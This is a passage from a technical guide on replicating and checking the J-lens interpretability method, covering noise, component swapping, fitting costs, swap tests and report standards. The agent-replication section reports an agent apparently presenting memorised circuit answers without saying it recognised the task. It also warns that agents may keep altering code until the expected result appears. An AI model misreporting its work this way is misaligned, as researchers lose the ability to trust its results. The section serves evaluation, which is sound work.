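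If the 0.05 is the change caused by the 40th prompt, that prompt's matrix differs from the average by about 40 × 5 = 200 percent of the average's size. If this is typical, averaging 40 such matrices leaves an error of about $200/\sqrt{40}$, or 32 percent, which is much larger than 0.05. The lens may still be usable, since rankings can stay accurate despite a lot of noise.

### Comparing two matrices

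Two matrices fitted on the same prompts with the same settings should agree almost exactly. If the prompts differ, each matrix has its own noise. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared size of the noise from one prompt, relative to the squared size of the true matrix. Lenses fitted on $n_A$ and $n_B$ prompts should then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon^2/n_A)(1+\varepsilon^2/n_B)}}$$

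In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, lenses fitted on two sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987, so $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.33. With that much noise, a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts should have a similarity of about 0.993 to one fitted on 25 prompts and 0.998 to one fitted on 100. A similarity of 0.96, which the hook on the wrong side of the block gave, is too low to be sampling noise.

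The expected similarity has to be worked out separately for each layer, because a single threshold could fail a correct early layer or pass a faulty late one. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* warns that early layers can remain noisy even with 1,000 prompts, while late ones converge tightly.

The best comparison is with another lens for the same model. The Olmo lenses' author knew of none and instead checked the code against a lens for Qwen3.5-4B. Neuronpedia now has a lens for the base version of Olmo 3 7B, so a direct comparison is possible once the settings match.

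### Replacing one component at a time

If the new program still gives a different result, the replicator next finds out which component is responsible. They start with the released version of every component and replace one at a time with their own, rerunning the test after each change and keeping the earlier replacements in place. The last run uses the replicator's complete program, so the difference must appear at some step. Restoring each original component before replacing the next takes the same number of runs, but it can miss a difference that only appears when two components change together.

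Each component also has an output that one can compare directly, which is often faster than waiting for a final score:

| Component | What should match |
|---|---|
| Model loader | The model's own logits on one prompt |
| Text | The token numbers of the first few sequences |
| Positions | The list of positions that enter the average |
| Averaging | The matrix from a single short prompt |
| Decoder | The top ten words for one saved activation and matrix |
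| Scorer | The target's rank in one saved list of logits |

The decoder and the scorer are good places to start because replacing them doesn't require a new fit.

A changed result doesn't always mean that the new component has a bug. Suppose the new code numbers each layer by the vector entering it, both when it fits the lens and when it reads activations. The new code is consistent, and its only fault is that its layer 10 is the released code's layer 9. But if the replicator replaces only the fitting code, the program applies one layer's matrix to another layer's activation, and the results get worse. Replacing the reading code as well fixes the problem.

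*JLence* stores the fitted matrix under a filename that contains only the model's name, and several of its scripts reuse that file. If someone changes the text or the skipped positions without deleting the file, a script could load the old matrix and make the change appear to have no effect. Anthropic's code can also save a checkpoint during a fit, so each variant should have its own file.

### The cost of fitting

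Each prompt needs one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream, and the same passes give the matrices for all layers. With $P$ parameters, $T$ tokens per prompt, $d$ coordinates and $n$ prompts, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

$$2 \times P \times T \times d \times n$$

The engineer who fitted the lens on GPT-2 medium found that a formula of this kind matched the measured time to within about 5 percent. The table assumes 128 tokens per prompt.

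| Model | Coordinates | Backward passes, 25 prompts | Backward passes, 1,000 prompts | Operations, 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 19,200 | 768,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 64,000 | 2.56 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5,120 | 128,000 | 5.12 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |

The largest model here needs fewer than seven times as many passes as the smallest, but about 1,450 times as much computation, because each pass goes through a much larger network.

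GPT-2 medium took 40 minutes for 100 prompts on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU. The 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took about nine minutes per prompt on a laptop. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that fitting a lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour for four prompts on eight H200s, which are much more powerful than the L4. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, though his team didn't check it very thoroughly.

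To save time, a replicator can stop the backward pass at the earliest layer of interest. A fit that covers only the upper half of the model then takes about half as long. The split-half test requires no extra fitting if the replicator fits the two halves separately, saves both, and then combines them with the merge function in Anthropic's code. Using a released lens requires no backward passes, so anyone who has one can run the constant ranking, read the top tokens and try swaps before deciding whether to fit a new lens.

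### Reading the words and testing swaps

Anyone checking a lens should read its top tokens unfiltered. The online tool *Jacobian Lens Playground* removes chat markers, end-of-text markers and entries containing only spaces from its ranked list, which could hide signs that a lens is returning filler.

A swap's settings can change its result. Neuronpedia's team noticed that on smaller models it was easy to push the activation too far, and that they had to swap at fewer layers to get the result they wanted. Choosing the layers by whether the swap works is fine for a demonstration, but in a test it would bias the success rate upwards, so the replicator should choose them on one set of questions and report the results on another.

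The type of question matters just as much. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals and similar facts, 42 of 48 swaps gave the matching new answer. Swaps between months worked less often, swaps between animals rarely worked, and all 48 swaps between numbers failed. Doubling the strength of the swap often did produce the right answer. Someone who tried only numbers at the normal strength would have recorded a complete failure on a model where swaps between countries usually worked. Country questions are a sensible place to start, but their intermediates and answers are the most likely to overlap, so the answer swap has to be run alongside them.

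Gurnee and colleagues sometimes used another concept from the same category as a control, instead of a random direction. In one experiment, they asked a model to name a country that a sentence was *not* describing. When they removed the described country's direction in the early workspace layers, the model mistakenly named that country about five times as often. An equally large change to a different country's direction had a much smaller effect. This control is stricter than a random direction because it also rules out the possibility that changing any country's direction would have the same effect.

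### The GPT-2 failure as a worked example

*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* used a rewrite of Anthropic's code, but running the original on a rented GPU would probably have been quicker. A fit on 150 sequences of 128 tokens takes 115,200 backward passes on GPT-2 small, or about 16 minutes at the speed the engineer got on GPT-2 medium.

Anthropic never claimed that its lens was better at next-token prediction, so writing down Anthropic's own test would have revealed a problem before any fitting. Three further steps would then separate the possible explanations: comparing the author's matrix with one produced by Anthropic's code from the same text and settings, scoring both lenses on hidden intermediates in GPT-2, and running the author's code on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where *JLence* found "Paris" in the middle layers. The author had already suggested a Qwen model of about this size as a next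 step that could run on a CPU.

| Explanation | The two matrices for GPT-2 | Intermediates in GPT-2, with Anthropic's code | The author's code on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | differ | either result is possible | "Paris" probably missing from the middle layers |
| The wrong test | match | J-lens better than the logit lens | "Paris" appears early |
| No effect in GPT-2 | match | J-lens no better than the logit lens | "Paris" appears early |

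A real absence is the hardest of these to establish because GPT-2 answers so few two-step questions correctly. In the study of five small models, GPT-2 small got only 7 of 90 right. Even if swaps failed on all seven, the true success rate could be as high as 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To lower that limit to 5 percent, swaps would have to fail on 59 correctly answered questions, and at GPT-2 small's accuracy, getting that many would take about 760 questions. A replicator with only 90 questions can report that swaps failed, but can't conclude that GPT-2 lacks the effect.

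### Replication by AI agents

The GPT-2 author had AI help with all of the code, and some people now give AI more of the work. Nanda reports that a coding agent replicated the J-lens "pretty well" when given the paper. He still strongly recommends checking that the lens performs well and reading some of the results, especially if the agent worked with little supervision. He found the paper's evaluations very useful for this, but it's harder to make sure an agent implemented them correctly. The questions also have to suit the model, because if an agent copies Anthropic's prompts unchanged, the lens could appear to fail only because the model can't answer them.

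Recovering a published finding turns out to be a poor test of an agent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from earlier papers and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent could run the logit lens, inspect attention patterns and patch activations. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. Across six tasks, the agent came fairly close to the human researchers. So did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, although it couldn't test any of its ideas.

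Claude may have known some of the answers already. When the team asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, without giving it any experimental results, it listed attention heads by number and described what they do. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. Most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, and some didn't match the published ones, so someone looking for signs of copying would probably have missed it. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. On other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

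To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the mixture was noise, so memory can't fully explain it. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude remembered the answers or that it could still work them out from the noisy results. Suppose the logit lens gives the right word a probability of 0.9. In a mixture with 70 percent noise, that word keeps about 0.27 and some random word gets about 0.63. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt while the right one keeps coming back, an agent that looks at ten prompts can still work out the answer.

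An agent's correct answer can also be marked wrong because it disagrees with a published claim. An earlier paper described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. On another task, however, the published groups scored only 0.02. The score also depends only on the grouping, so an agent that grouped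 the heads correctly but described them wrongly would score just as well.

A more direct test for a lens is to plant a fault. The replicator could give the agent a lens fitted on the wrong side of each block, or one with the vocabulary shuffled, and see whether the agent reports a problem. This test matters more now that the J-lens paper is public, because a model trained since July 2026 may have read it and expect the J-lens to perform best. Such an agent may keep changing the code until it gets that result, so its full log, including the runs it discarded, is part of the evidence.

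### What a replication report should state

The check starts with the lens's conventions, because nobody can interpret its numbers without them. They include the target layer, the skipped positions, the text and number of prompts, the order of averaging, whether a layer's number refers to the vector entering or leaving that layer, and whether the best rank is 0 or 1. The exact model version matters too. *jspace lenses*, a collection for five open models, records the version of each model at the time of fitting, and other collections could easily do the same.

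The report should also list every deviation from the original, even those that seem harmless. Nanda's team, for example, lists its changes to the prompts, questions and metric, and acknowledges that its poetry and arithmetic tests might have failed because of experimenter error. Without that information, a reader might take those failures as evidence about the model. If the fit is reliable only at some layers, the report should name them, as promised for the *olmo-3-7b-jlens* lenses.

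A report should describe failed attempts because they are useful to other people. The Olmo author's account of four wrong versions is probably more helpful to the next replicator than the lenses that finally worked. The report should also say how many layers, swap strengths and position settings the replicator tried, because the best result from 40 settings is much weaker evidence than the same result from one setting chosen beforehand.

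Finally, the report should give the thresholds and the date the replicator fixed them. The thresholds should cover negative results too, for instance by setting how many correctly answered questions the test needs before a run of failed swaps counts as evidence of absence. If a threshold turns out to be a bad choice, as when a dataset accepts only one word and the lens returns a synonym, the report should give the result under the original rule first, then the new rule and the reason for the change.
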